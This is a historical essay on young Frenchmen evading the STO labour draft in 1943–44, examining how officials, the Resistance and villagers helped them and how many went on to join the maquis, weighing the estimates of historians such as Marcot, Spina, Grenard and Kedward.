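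The other man was the elder brother of Gaston Sussac, a farmer at Saint-Michel-de-Double. The gendarmes who brought his summons said it was a pity to go and help the enemy. He and a friend moved into an old house 500 metres away, lit no fires and came out only at night to eat. A gendarme called Prud'homme advised him to write to his family that he had decided at Périgueux station not to go to Germany. When gendarmes came to investigate two weeks later, the family showed them the letter. The brother hid from June 1943 until 26 March 1944.

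On 4 June 1943 the prefect of the Doubs reported that the police and gendarmes had a search card for each missing man but showed a softness that was "evident, but difficult to prove". The mayors, who had to deliver the summonses and see that the young men left, plainly disliked the task. Several had told him that they would resign. He thought they did not dare face their residents' reproaches and threats.

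The Resistance was putting pressure on these officials as well. None of the Franche-Comté leaflets that Marcot collected from before 1943 addressed police, gendarmes or mayors, but 21 per cent of those from organised groups in 1943 did. A July leaflet asked gendarmes to make their searches "spectacular but ineffective". Marcot also found leaflets that threatened traitors with punishment: three from 1940 and 1941, none from 1942 and 21 from 1943. The Resistance sometimes carried out these threats. In December the sub-prefect of Dole reported a wave of resignations among mayors in the northern Jura, whom both the Germans and the Resistance were threatening.

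Neighbours could be just as effective. In November 1943 the mayor of Viry, in the Jura, denounced two resisters who had been collecting for the maquis. Within days people had covered the village and his house with vengeful slogans, and he resigned.

The German commander at Besançon concluded in September 1943 that French police would not use their weapons against their compatriots when only German interests were at stake. He considered disarming them, but the Germans did not do so because they still needed the police to keep ordinary order. But in the Vaucluse, in the south-east, the police and gendarmes kept looking for evaders, and a local newspaper printed some evaders' names in December. Archives Vaucluse's *Et le SOT devint STO* (2023) puts the rate of evasion there at about 20 per cent. Some of these men were caught, and others escaped because officials forgot about them.

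### False papers and burned files

Resisters also attacked the records that the draft depended on. In Franche-Comté, they destroyed files or offices at Belfort on 21 January 1943 and at Vesoul on 14 March. According to Spina, from that summer groups burned files in Lyon, Marseille, Lille and several other towns, often with help from someone inside the office. After resisters burned the office at Versailles in May 1944, the Germans deported twelve members of their network.

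On 14 July 1943 the Resistance set up the Committee of Action against Deportation in Paris, under the journalist Yves Farge. It brought together parties, unions and movements, and Farge ran it like a clandestine labour ministry. He paid the groups that were working against the draft and raised money from employers. In August he got an informant appointed head of Bichelonne's private office. His deputy organised the mass production of false papers at Montrouge, just outside Paris. In February 1944 Léo Hamon, who was responsible for youth on the committee, burned 200,000 registration cards at the STO's headquarters in Paris. The cards were for men born in 1924, whom the authorities had not yet sent away.

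Most of this came too late to explain the failure in Franche-Comté, where the deadline had passed two weeks before the committee existed. The papers and fires probably mattered more later. They helped men stay hidden for a year or more and made it much harder for Sauckel to revive the draft in 1944.

### The BBC campaign

From 11 November 1940, the BBC's French service broadcast against volunteering to work in Germany. In 1942 one of its team, Jean Oberlé, devised the slogan "Ne va pas en Allemagne" ("Don't go to Germany"), and in 1943 the service broadcast it nearly 1,500 times, whispered to an insistent tune. Speakers also appealed to separate groups. Henri Queuille, a former agriculture minister, spoke to farmers, and the lawyer Pierre Laroque spoke to civil servants. The BBC warned zealous officials and policemen by name. Informants inside the French administration sent it documents,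 so it could report almost immediately on living conditions in Germany and sometimes on the talks between Laval and the Germans.

Only the BBC could give people a national picture, because the censors kept news of protests out of the French press. People in Lille heard about the strikes in Lyon through its broadcasts. In March 1943 it built a legend around 5,000 evaders in the Haute-Savoie, some of the first men to take to the hills. Men already in hiding learned that thousands of others had done the same and that people abroad admired them. The broadcasts exaggerated, but Spina thinks they encouraged men elsewhere to break the law.

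It is very hard to say how much the radio by itself reduced departures. Vichy's propaganda delegate in the Doubs wrote in September 1943 that the population listened eagerly to foreign broadcasts, and that the young would do anything rather than work in Germany. But he was explaining why his own propaganda had failed, so he had some reason to blame London. The BBC had also been attacking the draft every day in the autumn of 1942, when the trains to Germany were full.

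### Did the Resistance make disobedience legitimate?

Marcot argues that the hardest obstacle for a man in early 1943 was probably moral, with practical obstacles coming second. Evading made him an outlaw, and school and military service had taught him that a good citizen obeys the law and serves his country. The Resistance and de Gaulle's Free French appealed to those same rules. They told him that Vichy no longer had the right to speak for France, so its labour law was not a real law and his duty to his country was to stay. It was hard for a man to claim on his own that he was right and the state was wrong, but as one of many who answered to another authority, he could disobey Vichy and still think of himself as dutiful.

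Marcot thinks it impossible to separate patriotism from a wish to stay at home among the evaders' motives, because both were reasons to refuse. But any evader could give patriotism as his reason, sincerely or not, and this could reassure parents, farmers and gendarmes as well as the man himself. Marcot also allows that people could refuse to go to Germany while sharing Vichy's fear of reprisals and disliking armed attacks. Every refusal, whatever the motive, made the Resistance look effective, which encouraged other men to refuse.

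This explains why people helped the men in hiding. A farmer who fed a stranger was taking a risk for someone else, and the gendarme Prud'homme gained nothing from the letter. Such people had to believe that the men they helped were not criminals. Marcot's account also fits the collapse of Vichy's local administration, which began among the mayors and gendarmes who had the most contact with their neighbours.

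But the argument relies heavily on leaflets, which are better evidence of the authority the Resistance claimed than of what evaders believed. Marcot notes that the Resistance was presenting disobedience as the choice of the majority before that was true. The timing is also a problem, because the Resistance was condemning the labour draft long before men stopped obeying it, and during the great departures of February and March 1943 people were blaming the Resistance for its failure. In July, prefects reported that people approved of calling up the whole 1922 age group, which suggests that the public still accepted the state's right to draft, whereas Marcot thinks the break with Vichy over legitimacy was already beyond repair.

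From 1943 evaders could regularise their position by working in a protected factory. In the Jura and the Haute-Saône, the two departments of Franche-Comté with reliable figures, 60 per cent did so. This is also evidence against the strongest version of Marcot's claim, because most of these men, it seems, had objected to leaving France and were glad to be legal again, even if that meant working for Germany at home. Marcot answers with the case of Lucien Didier, who left a hideout in the Vosges in May 1943 to return to his office job at Peugeot and by the autumn was one of the plant's leading saboteurs, though Marcot does not claim that Didier was typical.

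It is hard to tell whether officials acted because they thought an authority was legitimate or because they feared it. Marcot writes that the police still obeyed orders from above, which now came from the Resistance instead of Vichy. That seems too strong, since nobody had ordered Prud'homme to help the Sussacs, whose house his colleagues visited for coffee. The mayors of the northern Jura were resigning under threat from two sides, which is closer to refusing both authorities than to choosing one.

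A shortage of men left to send can explain only part of the collapse. Franche-Comté had already sent more than 8,500 workers by the end of April, and prefects across France were warning that they could take no more men without stripping the farms of workers. Spina gives the shortage as one of three reasons for the collapse, along with a society determined not to obey and more effective sabotage by the Resistance. But the nearly 250,000 evaders outnumbered the 220,000 workers Sauckel wanted for May and June, so there were enough men in France to fill those quotas if the authorities could have found them and put them on trains.

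The practical changes probably explain the timing best. By June there was farm work, the weather was warm, food was easier to find, and Vichy had just given farming families a reason of their own to hide people. Marcot's argument does more to explain why so many people were willing to help. An evader needed a farmer to feed him, neighbours to keep quiet, and often a gendarme who did not look too hard. Most of these helpers had not been summoned themselves.

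## How did young men in hiding become the maquis?

### The first camps

A farmer could pass off one or two evaders as hired hands, but hardly twenty. In late 1942, a few organisers began setting up camps in empty buildings in the hills. In December, workers summoned under the September law started taking refuge at Ambel, a farm in the Vercors, a high limestone plateau south-west of Grenoble. Spina names two other groups from that winter that lasted, one led by Robert Leblanc in Normandy and the other by Henri Romans-Petit in the Ain, north-east of Lyon. Most of the others soon broke up, and few outsiders knew they existed.

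Georges Guingouin, the communist who blew up the viaduct near Limoges, was a village schoolteacher whom Vichy had dismissed. He went into hiding in February 1941, long before the draft, after police searched his home. For two years he moved between friends' houses and shelters he built himself. He set up a camp only in April 1943. According to Grenard's *Les instituteurs dans les maquis*, the camp had five men at the start and about a hundred by the autumn.

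The encyclopedia entry *Maquis* describes the fugitives in the mountains before 1943 as having no organisation, arms, money, direction or name. Of these, they got the name first. In French, *maquis* means dense scrub, and *The Mountains as a Place of Resistance* (Gastaut, 2024) notes that during the war the word came to mean both the hiding place and the group that hid there. *Prendre le maquis*, "to take to the scrub", was a Corsican expression. Chemins de mémoire's *The maquis* dates its wartime use from late 1942, while Spina thinks the word entered everyday speech in the first half of March 1943. Both can be right, since a phrase may circulate for months before most people hear it. French people were hearing a great deal about the Haute-Savoie during those two weeks.

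### The Haute-Savoie in March 1943

The Haute-Savoie, in the Alps on the Swiss border, was occupied by Italian troops. In early March, during the mass departures for Germany, thousands of evaders went up into its forests and mountains. No Resistance movement had told them to go. Some had come from distant parts of France hoping to cross into Switzerland, and stayed when they found they could not.

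Newspapers abroad portrayed the young men in hiding as an army. Swiss and British correspondents sent reports from the frontier, and papers as far away as New Zealand printed them. *French Guerrillas*, a Wanganui Chronicle story of 17 March on Papers Past, claimed that Allied planes had dropped arms, ammunition and food every night since the 8th. The guerrillas supposedly had anti-aircraft guns, had shot down three German bombers and were commanded by British and French officers. The next day, *French Defiance*, a New Zealand Herald story also on Papers Past, repeated The Times's estimate of 15,000 to 17,000 guerrillas, about three times the BBC's already exaggerated figure of 5,000.

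Most of this was untrue. The Royal Air Force planned its first arms drop in the Haute-Savoie for the night of 14 March, so it cannot have been dropping arms there every night for a week. The reports also disagreed about whether Italian troops were attacking the guerrillas or taking no part in the hunt. The Herald admitted that it had no reliable news, because Axis troops had cut the telephone and telegraph lines to Switzerland.

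The more modest reports are easier to believe. Allied-controlled Algiers radio had told the men that "the hour of deliverance is at hand", but within days it reported that they had almost no food or ammunition. The Wanganui Chronicle's *French Waiting* (1943) cites a Geneva newspaper report that a hundred of them had surrendered because the authorities were arresting the villagers who fed them. A dispatch of 24 March, in Papers Past's *Refusal of French*, described those who gave up as a small minority and reported that many of the men had reached the foothills by lorry, so somebody must have been helping them.

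The evaders expected far more than the Resistance could give. Claude Bourdet of Combat later wrote that people outside the Resistance imagined a powerful organisation. Young men arrived in the countryside expecting someone to take charge of them, and they soon asked for weapons. The movements' regional leaders sent increasingly desperate appeals for help. Some early camps did not last until summer. According to MRN (2022), the schoolteacher Albert André helped create a camp in the Haute-Savoie that took in evaders from the spring, but the Italians broke it up in May. He then moved closer to the communist fighters and formed another group at Lornay.

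### Why the leaders had not wanted camps

Camps in the hills were not part of any Resistance leadership's plans, so Grenard warns against seeing the maquis as the natural next step for the Resistance. The Communist Party had called for armed struggle since the summer of 1941, but it meant its fighters, the Francs-tireurs et partisans (FTP), to operate in the towns, where the party had its workers. The southern movements had merged their armed groups into a Secret Army in 1942, under General Charles Delestraint, but it was to wait for the Allied landing before it fought.

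De Gaulle's Free French preferred small sabotage teams. The Allies did not want early guerrilla attacks that might make Germany send more troops to France before the landing. According to *Resistance on the Eve of D-Day* (2024), a chapter in a history of France at war, London and Algiers learned only gradually during 1943 how many mountain refuges had formed.

There were also practical objections. Nobody had organised anything like this across a whole country, under full occupation and with the state helping the invader. The evaders had no military or political training, and might only want to hide. Camps needed money, food, clothing and leaders long before they could fight. The public readily accepted men hiding in the hills, but many people feared that armed bands would bring German reprisals, civil war or a communist rising. The movements recruited mainly among the young and workers, so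 the draft was also taking their own members, and they warned London that they might lose their troops.

Outside the Vercors, local organisers were settling men in farms and sheepfolds before their leaders had decided anything. "We were caught unprepared," Frenay admitted in April 1943. Spina concludes that nobody in the Resistance wanted the maquis to be born, but this is a little too sweeping. In January, Yves Farge had proposed to Moulin a mountain stronghold in the Vercors, which was Pierre Dalloz's idea. Farge went on to pay for and supply the evaders whom the movement Franc-Tireur had already placed there.

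### The quarrel over money

Moulin was in London from 15 February to 19 March 1943, and at first he did not understand what was happening. His secretary, Daniel Cordier, was alone in Lyon with the money that London sent for the movements. The three southern movements had just merged as the Mouvements unis de la Résistance (MUR), and their leaders immediately needed several times their usual funds to feed the men in the hills. They learned that, for technical reasons, the March payments would not increase. Frenay and Emmanuel d'Astier, the head of Libération, sent out a joint order for a general insurrection against the departures, partly to force London's hand. Other leaders, including the MUR's secretary-general, made sure that nobody carried it out.

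On 12 March the leaders met at 5 rue de l'Hôtel-de-Ville in Lyon. Cordier felt "morally stoned", and even his friend Farge threatened to disown him. He was about to hand over 800,000 francs for the evaders on his own authority when a message from Moulin allowed him to raise the payments. The 800,000 francs would have come to 160 francs each if there had really been 5,000 men in the Haute-Savoie. That day Farge also sent four resisters to the Alps to look for farms that could hide evaders. When they returned to Lyon on the 15th, they walked into a police trap at the address where the leaders had met.

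Moulin also arranged the arms drop of 14 March, but it did not go as planned. Flying supplies into the Alps was difficult, and the resisters on the ground lacked the means to receive them.

Spina writes that Moulin increased the payments but did not yet see that the draft called for far more money, while Grenard writes that he refused the movements the money they needed to equip the maquis. Both write that Frenay thought Moulin and London had robbed him of the Secret Army, and that Moulin feared he would use the camps to build a second one. Moulin had also worked hard to keep military command separate from the movements' politics. In April and May, Frenay was tempted to take American money for the maquis in return for intelligence, which led to his last conflict with Moulin.

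Frenay founded the National Maquis Service at Easter to run the camps. Grenard dates it to the summer of 1943, after several months of tension. By then it answered to the MUR's directing committee and was independent of the Secret Army, and the Free French had agreed to larger budgets. Frenay probably announced the service at Easter, and it began to work properly some months later. Its head, Michel Brault, then fell out with Farge, who wanted a say over the maquis through his committee against deportation. Brault left for London, and the service disappeared in the spring of 1944. In the year or so it lasted, people in the departments did most of the work of turning evaders into fighters.

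### What turned a refuge into a fighting unit

Historians distinguish a refuge maquis, whose members only hid, from a combat maquis, whose members trained and attacked. Many groups began as refuges and later took up fighting, but some never did. Grenard notes that refuge camps kept forming until the liberation, because many evaders did not want military discipline or the risks of combat.

Above all, fighting units lacked leaders. Many men who had commanded soldiers were still prisoners in Germany, and the evaders had never done military service. Officers who were free often saw no military value in the camps. In February 1943 the MUR asked Major Jean Vallette d'Osia, who already belonged to the Secret Army in the Haute-Savoie, to take charge of the evaders there. He reportedly replied that he would not lead a herd of calves. A few months later he took command of the department's maquis.

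Village schoolteachers filled many of the gaps in leadership. They were used to managing young men, and some evaders had been their pupils. The best qualified had trained as reserve officers, and many teachers also worked as town-hall secretaries, so they had administrative experience. Most were on the left, and Vichy had dismissed or retired a number of them in 1940. The historian Jacques Canaud, whose count Grenard cites, found that teachers made up only 5 per cent of the maquisards in the Morvan, in Burgundy, but that all of them held commands. In the Charente, the teacher André Chabanne, who had escaped from German captivity on his fourth attempt, founded a maquis in March 1943. He asked for an officer to take it over, but none came, and he eventually became a colonel commanding 1,800 men.

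Training took months. Robert Soulage, known as Sarrazac, ran a service called Périclès that set up schools for instructors, and in the Vercors Hubert Beuve-Méry led travelling teams that taught politics. Spina thinks the maquis did not seriously trouble the occupiers until around autumn 1943.

Musée Voulgre's *The introduction of the compulsory labour service (STO)* describes how a newcomer to the camps in the Double, a large forest in the Dordogne, destroyed his identity papers and took a new name. One man became Zazou because he was always singing a song of that title. Recruits learned to handle weapons and stand guard, and a man had to be able to stay awake on guard before the others accepted him. The new names were probably a precaution as well as a ritual, since a prisoner could not betray real names he had never known.

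Leaders mostly put camps in inhabited hills rather than high mountains, close enough to a village to get food and far enough away to escape. In the far south, maquis kept clear of the coastal plain and the Spanish frontier. According to *Un aspect de la résistance méridionale* (2004), they harassed the enemy but refused open battle.

### The Ain camps

In the department of the Ain, for example, a market gardener named Marcel Démia had been placing evaders on isolated farms and was finding it hard to manage. Romans-Petit came to help him at the end of 1942. He hid men in twos and threes around the hill villages of Aranc, Montgriffon and Corlier, and encouraged them to find work. By January 1943 about twenty were living at Les Gorges, an abandoned farm at the bottom of a ravine.

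In May another organiser, Pierre Marcault, gathered evaders and a few volunteers on a hill near Izenave. They slept under branches and sheets of corrugated iron, and local farmers fed them. Romans-Petit met them on the night of 9 June and, fearing that they would lose heart, moved them to Les Gorges. He could not afford food for everyone, so he left the evaders who had jobs with farmers or craftsmen where they were and kept in touch with them.

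Marcault ran a school for camp leaders at Les Gorges. Romans-Petit had wanted to recruit officers and sergeants from the army that Vichy lost in November 1942, but few applied, because maquisards had a reputation as terrorists. The school closed at the end of July, and its graduates went to camps at Granges, Cize and elsewhere. In August the Secret Army and the MUR gave Romans-Petit authority over the camps that had formed on their own in the department. He allowed no more than sixty men in each.

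From September every recruit went first to a sorting camp near Nantua, where the staff questioned him and tested his fitness. They wanted to catch Vichy's agents and to take only men who were strong enough in body and mind. This was a clear break with the earlier hiding places, since a refuge would have no reason to turn away a weak man. Those who passed did a month of training and guard duty.

The camps survived their first searches partly because the local gendarmes were on their side. On 28 June, 72 men of Vichy's mobile police came to search the Retord plateau. Gendarmes from Brénod guided them to a farm that the maquis had left three months earlier, where someone had lit a fire to make it look occupied. An inspector reported that a red flare had gone up as his men got off the buses. The police arrested nobody. On 1 July the Germans made their own search and caught five men.

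In September the maquisards began to supply themselves from Vichy's stores. On the night of the 10th they raided a depot of the Chantiers de la jeunesse, Vichy's compulsory youth camps, at Artemare and took uniforms. Later that month Henri Girousse, one of their officers, let himself be locked overnight in an army warehouse at Bourg-en-Bresse and noted where everything was. The next evening the men raided it and loaded ten tons of supplies in under twenty minutes.

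Weapons took longer to arrive. Vallette d'Osia, who had refused to lead "calves" in February, visited the Ain in July and asked the British legation in Switzerland to arm the maquis. The Special Operations Executive (SOE), the British service that supported resistance abroad, was reluctant to send more than the minimum because nobody could vouch for the men's discipline. In September, SOE officer Richard Heslop and Jean Rosenthal of the Free French secret service came to inspect camps in the Alps and the Ain. On 3 November, a parachute drop delivered 197 Sten submachine guns and 50 pistols to the Ain.

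On 11 November 1943, the anniversary of the 1918 armistice, about 200 maquisards marched through the town of Oyonnax in stolen uniforms. At the war memorial they laid a wreath shaped like the Cross of Lorraine, de Gaulle's emblem, with the words "From tomorrow's victors to those of 14–18". Romans-Petit wanted to disprove Pétain's description of the maquis as terrorists. He also wanted the Germans to see the Resistance's strength and discipline, according to Chemins de mémoire's *11 November 1943*. The gendarmes of Nantua and the police of Oyonnax helped make the march possible.

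Romans-Petit had about 485 men at the end of 1943, so some two-fifths of them must have taken part in the Oyonnax parade on 11 November. The parade had no military value, but a journalist from the maquis photographed it and another man filmed it. London radio reported it, and on 31 December the MUR printed the story in a forged issue of the *Nouvelliste*, a collaborationist daily in Lyon. *November 11, 1943 parade in Oyonnax* puts the print run at 30,000 copies.

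### Kedward's outlaws

For *In Search of the Maquis* (1993), H. R. Kedward drew on interviews with people who had lived through these events and on the archives of seven southern departments, from the Lot to the Gard. He wanted to explain how the maquis lived among country people more than to list its ambushes. Kasten (1994) summarises his findings in a review, *H. R. Kedward, In Search of the Maquis*. The people who helped the maquis far outnumbered the maquisards, and they included teachers, priests, gendarmes, innkeepers and many women. Maquisards went to village dances and had local girlfriends, and local people called them "nos gars", "our lads". During the searches of summer 1943, the groups learned to get away in time and in good order, which they could do only if someone in the village warned them.

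Kedward calls this the "culture of the outlaw". Young men enjoyed the adventure, and villages that were disobeying Vichy themselves gave them a place. He explains the brief takeovers of towns such as Oyonnax as "inversion", a symbolic revolt that turned the social order upside down, with the outlaws behaving as the lawful army while the police stood aside. Romans-Petit simply wanted his men to look like soldiers, which is compatible with Kedward's reading. In *À portée d'hommes*, an essay on irregular fighters, Branche and Le Gac (2019) cite Kedward for the point that imitating a regular army can become a way of challenging the authorities. They also think that Eric Hobsbawm's idea of "social bandits", rural outlaws whom peasants protect, is still partly useful despite heavy criticism, and they mention a 1987 article by Jean-Marie Guillon that applied it to the maquis.

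*The guerrillas of Europe* (Johnson, 1993) credits Kedward with disproving the old view that the towns rebelled while the countryside stayed loyal to Pétain. Prefects reported that peasants laughed when Vichy's speakers mentioned its "National Revolution". Kedward's interviews also showed that women carried messages, restored contacts after arrests and, as the "woman at the door", watched the street and sent Germans the wrong way.

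Kedward also gives great weight to local memory. He argues that resisters in the Cévennes drew on the story of the Camisards, Protestants who rose against Louis XIV, and that those in the Aude drew on the story of the Cathars, medieval heretics. This is the hardest part of his account to test, because people who told him about the Camisards decades later may have made the connection after the war. French historians objected similarly to his use of interviews. Gildea reports in *The French Resistance and Its Legacy by Rod Kedward* that they told him "memory does not constitute history". Johnson notes that groups of former maquisards sometimes disagreed among themselves and asked Kedward to destroy the recording.

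The maquis also grew in places with no such past, such as the Ain, which had no Camisards but whose camps relied on much the same village help. Marcot thinks national and international forces mattered more than local peculiarities, which he sees largely as different mixtures of the same elements. Hills, empty farms and the scarcity of Germans explain much of where camps appeared. Local memory may have influenced how people justified helping more than whether they helped.

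Other critics doubt how widely Kedward's account applies. Kasten finds the later chapters, on the big battles of 1944, much weaker than the rest because they summarise other historians and do not use German military files. Weber, in *Hitting and running*, suspects that there were fewer maquisards than people later remembered, and points out that Kedward's book leaves out Polish immigrants, who resisted in large numbers further north. The Aveyron, where Font found little involvement among farmers, is one of the seven departments Kedward studied.

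### Requisitions and theft

Unlike evaders who worked for their keep on farms, men in the camps had to be fed without doing farm work. Sixty men eating half a kilo of bread each would need thirty kilos a day. Spina writes that farmers supplied the maquis without difficulty. That may be true of many villages in the summer of 1943, but not of everywhere, since Romans-Petit was already short of food for some twenty men in June. His raids on Vichy's depots fed and clothed the camps without taking anything from farmers.

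Leaders who took from farmers tried to make it look lawful. In several regions they called themselves "prefects of the maquis", as Guingouin did from the autumn of 1943, and issued decrees for the territory around their camps. Grenard thinks teachers' experience in town halls helped them draft the decrees. Kedward found that units disagreed about this role. Some thought their job was to kill Germans and cut railway lines, while others wanted to act as a kind of alternative government. A farmer might well accept decrees from a teacher he had known for years, though he had little choice when armed men were asking.

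Some armed bands had nothing to do with the Resistance. Grenard's *Maquis noirs et faux maquis* (2011) studies false maquis that appeared from 1942 between eastern France and Brittany, and robbed and extorted money from local people while claiming to be resisters. Farmers could not easily tell whether the armed strangers at their door at night were real maquis. The robberies also made it easier to believe Pétain when he called the maquis terrorists, so leaders like Romans-Petit had a practical reason to care about uniforms and discipline.

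## How many draft evaders joined the maquis, and how much of the maquis did they make up?

Most evaders never joined a maquis, but most maquisards in 1943 were evaders. The two percentages are easy to confuse. In a hypothetical department with 1,000 evaders and a maquis of 250 men, 150 of them evaders, 15 per cent of the evaders have joined the maquis and evaders make up 60 per cent of it. If 250 former soldiers then join, evaders fall to 30 per cent of the maquis, though the share of evaders who joined is still 15 per cent.

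### Evaders who joined a maquis

Spina estimates that 40,000 to 50,000 of the nearly 250,000 evaders, or 16 to 20 per cent, joined a maquis. He puts three-quarters on farms and a tenth at home, so his shares add up to between 101 and 105 per cent. Rounding may explain the excess, but some men also belong in both the farm and maquis groups, since Marcot found that evaders went back and forth between farms and camps very often until the spring of 1944. "Joining" a maquis could therefore mean anything from a few weeks in a hut to a year of fighting.

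Other national estimates are similar or lower. Chemins de mémoire gives at least 10 per cent. Joël Drogland's review of Stéphane Simonnet's 2015 history of the maquis, *A LIRE : Maquis et maquisards La Résistance en armes 1942-1944* (Theatrum Belli), gives 10 to 20 per cent. Alain Raffin and Jean-William Dereymez's *Typologie, sociologie et origine des camps* (Musée de la Résistance en ligne) gives about 20 per cent. These writers probably relied on much the same earlier work, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

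Marcot's regional estimates vary much more. He thinks 20 per cent of evaders in the Jura joined a maquis, but only 5 per cent in the neighbouring Doubs. Camps had been forming in the Jura since February 1943. Evaders in the Doubs could come out of hiding more easily, because they could regularise their position at the Peugeot works. That seems the most likely reason for the gap, though Marcot has no reliable regularisation figures for the Doubs to test it.

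The Jura suited the maquis, and if only 20 per cent of evaders joined there, a national share of 16 to 20 per cent looks rather high. Some departments in the Alps or the Limousin would have to be well above 20 per cent to offset places like the Doubs. Evaders also crossed departmental borders, so a man from Besançon who joined a camp in the Haute-Savoie could be missing from the Doubs figure.

The share who joined also depended on how many men the camps could take. Favereau-Brozen, who ran the National Maquis Service in the northern zone, thought that at least a third of evaders wanted to fight, or nearly 50,000 men in the north alone. Spina thinks that about as many joined a maquis in the whole of France. Favereau-Brozen may have been too optimistic, but the Resistance knew that the maquis could never feed and house all the evaders, as Romans-Petit found in the Ain. Some of the 80 per cent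 or more who never joined a maquis must have been willing to.

### How people counted the evaders

All the totals are estimates, because evaders tried to stay off every official list. Boivin (2003), a statistical study in *Les réfractaires au travail obligatoire*, is about the problem of counting evaders across the country. The evidence comes mainly from police lists, the Resistance's own claims and the cards that the state issued after the war.

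The police started their lists, such as the search cards in the Doubs, from the summonses, so the lists overcount evaders if they include men who had a lawful reason to stay. In the Isère, the department around Grenoble, nearly 500 of the 1,265 men summoned in the first month of the STO left for Germany, according to the Musée de la Résistance en ligne study. Some of the other 765 or so would have failed the medical examination or held an exempt job, so not all of them were evaders.

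Police lists also missed people because some men hid before receiving a summons and resisters burned files. The largest missing group may be the 100,000 or more conscripts who came home on leave and stayed in France, because the authorities had already counted them as departures. It is unclear whether Spina's total of nearly 250,000 evaders includes them. If it does not, there were about 350,000 evaders, and the 40,000 to 50,000 who joined a maquis were only 11 to 14 per cent of the total.

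The Resistance had reasons to exaggerate. In January 1944 the Communist Party declared that it was responsible for 26,059 evaders, 12,432 in the northern zone and 13,627 in the southern. That would be more than half of all the evaders in the maquis if they had all been in the party's camps, but the party may have included men it helped on farms. It was also competing with the other movements for money and influence, and an exact figure doesn't prove that anyone counted carefully. But the figure leaves out evaders who found a farm through relatives and had no contact with any movement.

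After the war the French state issued more than 108,000 evader's cards, fewer than half of Spina's total. A man could qualify if he had ignored a summons, hidden before one came, escaped from his assigned workplace or stayed in France after his first leave. He also had to show that he had lived outside the laws of the time, which must have been hard for someone who had quickly regularised his position. The figure excludes men who had died or did not apply.

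Evaders who had fought could also claim a veteran's card or, according to a ministerial reply published by the Assemblée nationale, a volunteer Resistance fighter's card. Evaders who became maquisards are therefore the most likely to be missing from the 108,000, although a man could perhaps hold both kinds of card. Dividing the 40,000 to 50,000 by the 108,000 cards would give 37 to 46 per cent, which is far too high.

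Some men who were never evaders may also have obtained cards, because the cards carried benefits. According to another reply in the Assemblée nationale, a holder's time in hiding counted as military service towards his pension, and he could receive a lump sum. His family could have the tricolour draped over his coffin. On balance, the number of cards almost certainly understates the number of evaders, since so many men had no reason or no means to apply.

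### The size of the maquis

Nobody kept a full list of maquis members either. Estimates suggest that the maquis grew quickly in 1943, changed little in size over the winter and doubled by the Normandy landings. Grenard puts its strength in the autumn of 1943 at 40,000 to 50,000 men in an article for IRHSES, a teachers' union history institute, but in 2019 he gave 25,000 to 40,000.

| Date | Estimated number of maquisards | Origin of the estimate |
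|---|---|---|
| Summer 1943 | about 25,000 | historians' estimate |
| Autumn 1943 | 25,000 to 40,000, or 40,000 to 50,000 | Grenard's two estimates |
| Start of 1944 | about 41,000 | historians' estimate |
| February 1944 | about 48,000 | Michel Brault's report to London |
| Spring 1944 | scarcely more than 50,000 | Chemins de mémoire |
| June 1944 | about 100,000 | Grenard |

Brault's figure is the only one in the table from the time. As head of the National Maquis Service, he was telling London what forces the Allies could use, so he had a strong reason to make them look large. He also counted "men of all ages" who had given up on a normal life, some of whom may not have been in camps. His figure is hard to reconcile with Spina's view that the maquis lost a quarter to a half of its men that winter. If the maquis had 45,000 men in the autumn, such losses would have left about 22,000 to 34,000.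 Either the autumn estimate is too low, or Brault's is too high, or many new men had already replaced those who left.

The numbers also depend on who counts as a maquisard. A ministry told the Assemblée nationale that, strictly speaking, the word means resisters who gathered in the maquis to take direct action together against the occupier. That definition excludes the men in refuge camps, and it would make the totals for the summer of 1943, when most camps had hardly any weapons, much smaller.

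### Evaders as a share of the maquis

Spina writes that evaders made up more than half of the maquis in 1943, and perhaps in 1944 too, and were its core until the end of that summer. The others included Jews, foreigners, deserters from the Axis armies and resisters whom the police had identified in the towns. According to Theatrum Belli, older men from the army that Vichy had lost in 1942 joined as the landings approached, and gendarmes joined in the last days before the liberation.

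Grenard's higher estimate of the whole maquis in the autumn of 1943 is 40,000 to 50,000, the same as Spina's estimate of the evaders who joined it. Both can be right, because men came and went and more passed through the camps than were there at any one time. But dividing the total strength of the maquis by the number of evaders gives the same 16 to 20 per cent as Spina's figures only by treating every maquisard as an evader. If 70 per cent of 45,000 maquisards were evaders, they would be about 13 per cent of Spina's 250,000 evaders.

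Evaders can hardly have been a majority of the maquis by June 1944. Even if all 50,000 who joined had stayed, they would have made up only half of a maquis of 100,000, and many had gone home.

Evaders made up a smaller share of the Resistance outside the maquis. Spina puts them at about 15 per cent of the activists of *Témoignage chrétien*, a clandestine Christian paper, and 20 per cent of those in the northern movements Libération-Nord and Défense de la France. They made up 30 per cent of a sample of 343 members of the army's resistance organisation who were under arrest at some point between 1942 and 1944. They were half of the men who escaped from France, mostly through Spain, often to join the Free French.

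### Why age does not prove motive

Few camps recorded why men joined, so historians often use age to estimate how many were evading the draft. In the Vercors, 60 per cent of the second wave of maquisards, who arrived between February 1943 and the Normandy landings, were of draft age. In March 1944, three-quarters of the men on the plateau of Glières, in the Haute-Savoie, were also of draft age.

But many maquisards of draft age might have joined the maquis without a draft. Men in their early twenties were less likely to have wives and children to support, and many older men were still prisoners of war. A Jewish student or a young communist wanted by the police could be of draft age and have a more urgent reason to hide. Spina himself warns that resisters of draft age did not necessarily join only because of the STO. A quarter of all French resisters in 1944 had been born between 1920 and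 1924, including people who never had to fear a summons, such as women.

The average age of resisters in the Lozère, in the southern uplands, fell from 33 or 34 in 1940–42 to 26 or 27 between November 1942 and June 1944. This suggests that the draft had an effect, but the Germans also occupied the south at the start of the second period, which may explain some of the fall. A better comparison is with the sabotage squads, which wanted men who had done military service. Members of the Vampires, a squad in Clermont-Ferrand, were about 28 to 30 years old, and almost none were evaders. The draft therefore seems to have changed the maquis much more than it changed the squads already fighting in the towns.

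Identifying evaders by age can also miss some of them, as one Vercors camp shows. Raffin and Dereymez studied C3, near Autrans, using a list of its forty men by their leader, Roméo Secchi, and information that its veterans had collected. In the spring of 1944 the camp held about a tenth of the 400 to 450 maquisards in the Vercors camps. The study classes 32 of its men, or 80 per cent, as evaders: 26 from the STO and six from the Relève, presumably workers who had refused to go when it became compulsory. The other eight were three regular soldiers, two foreigners, a Jew, a man who had run away from Vichy's youth camps and one whom the Resistance had called up.

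On 31 May 1944, 24 of the forty men in the camp were between 21 and 24 years old. The law of February 1943 covered men born from the last months of 1919 to the end of 1922, who would all have been in that age range. So the law covered at most 60 per cent of the camp, and at least two of the 26 STO evaders fell outside it. They may have been older workers whom officials had picked from factories, or younger men who left before their turn came.

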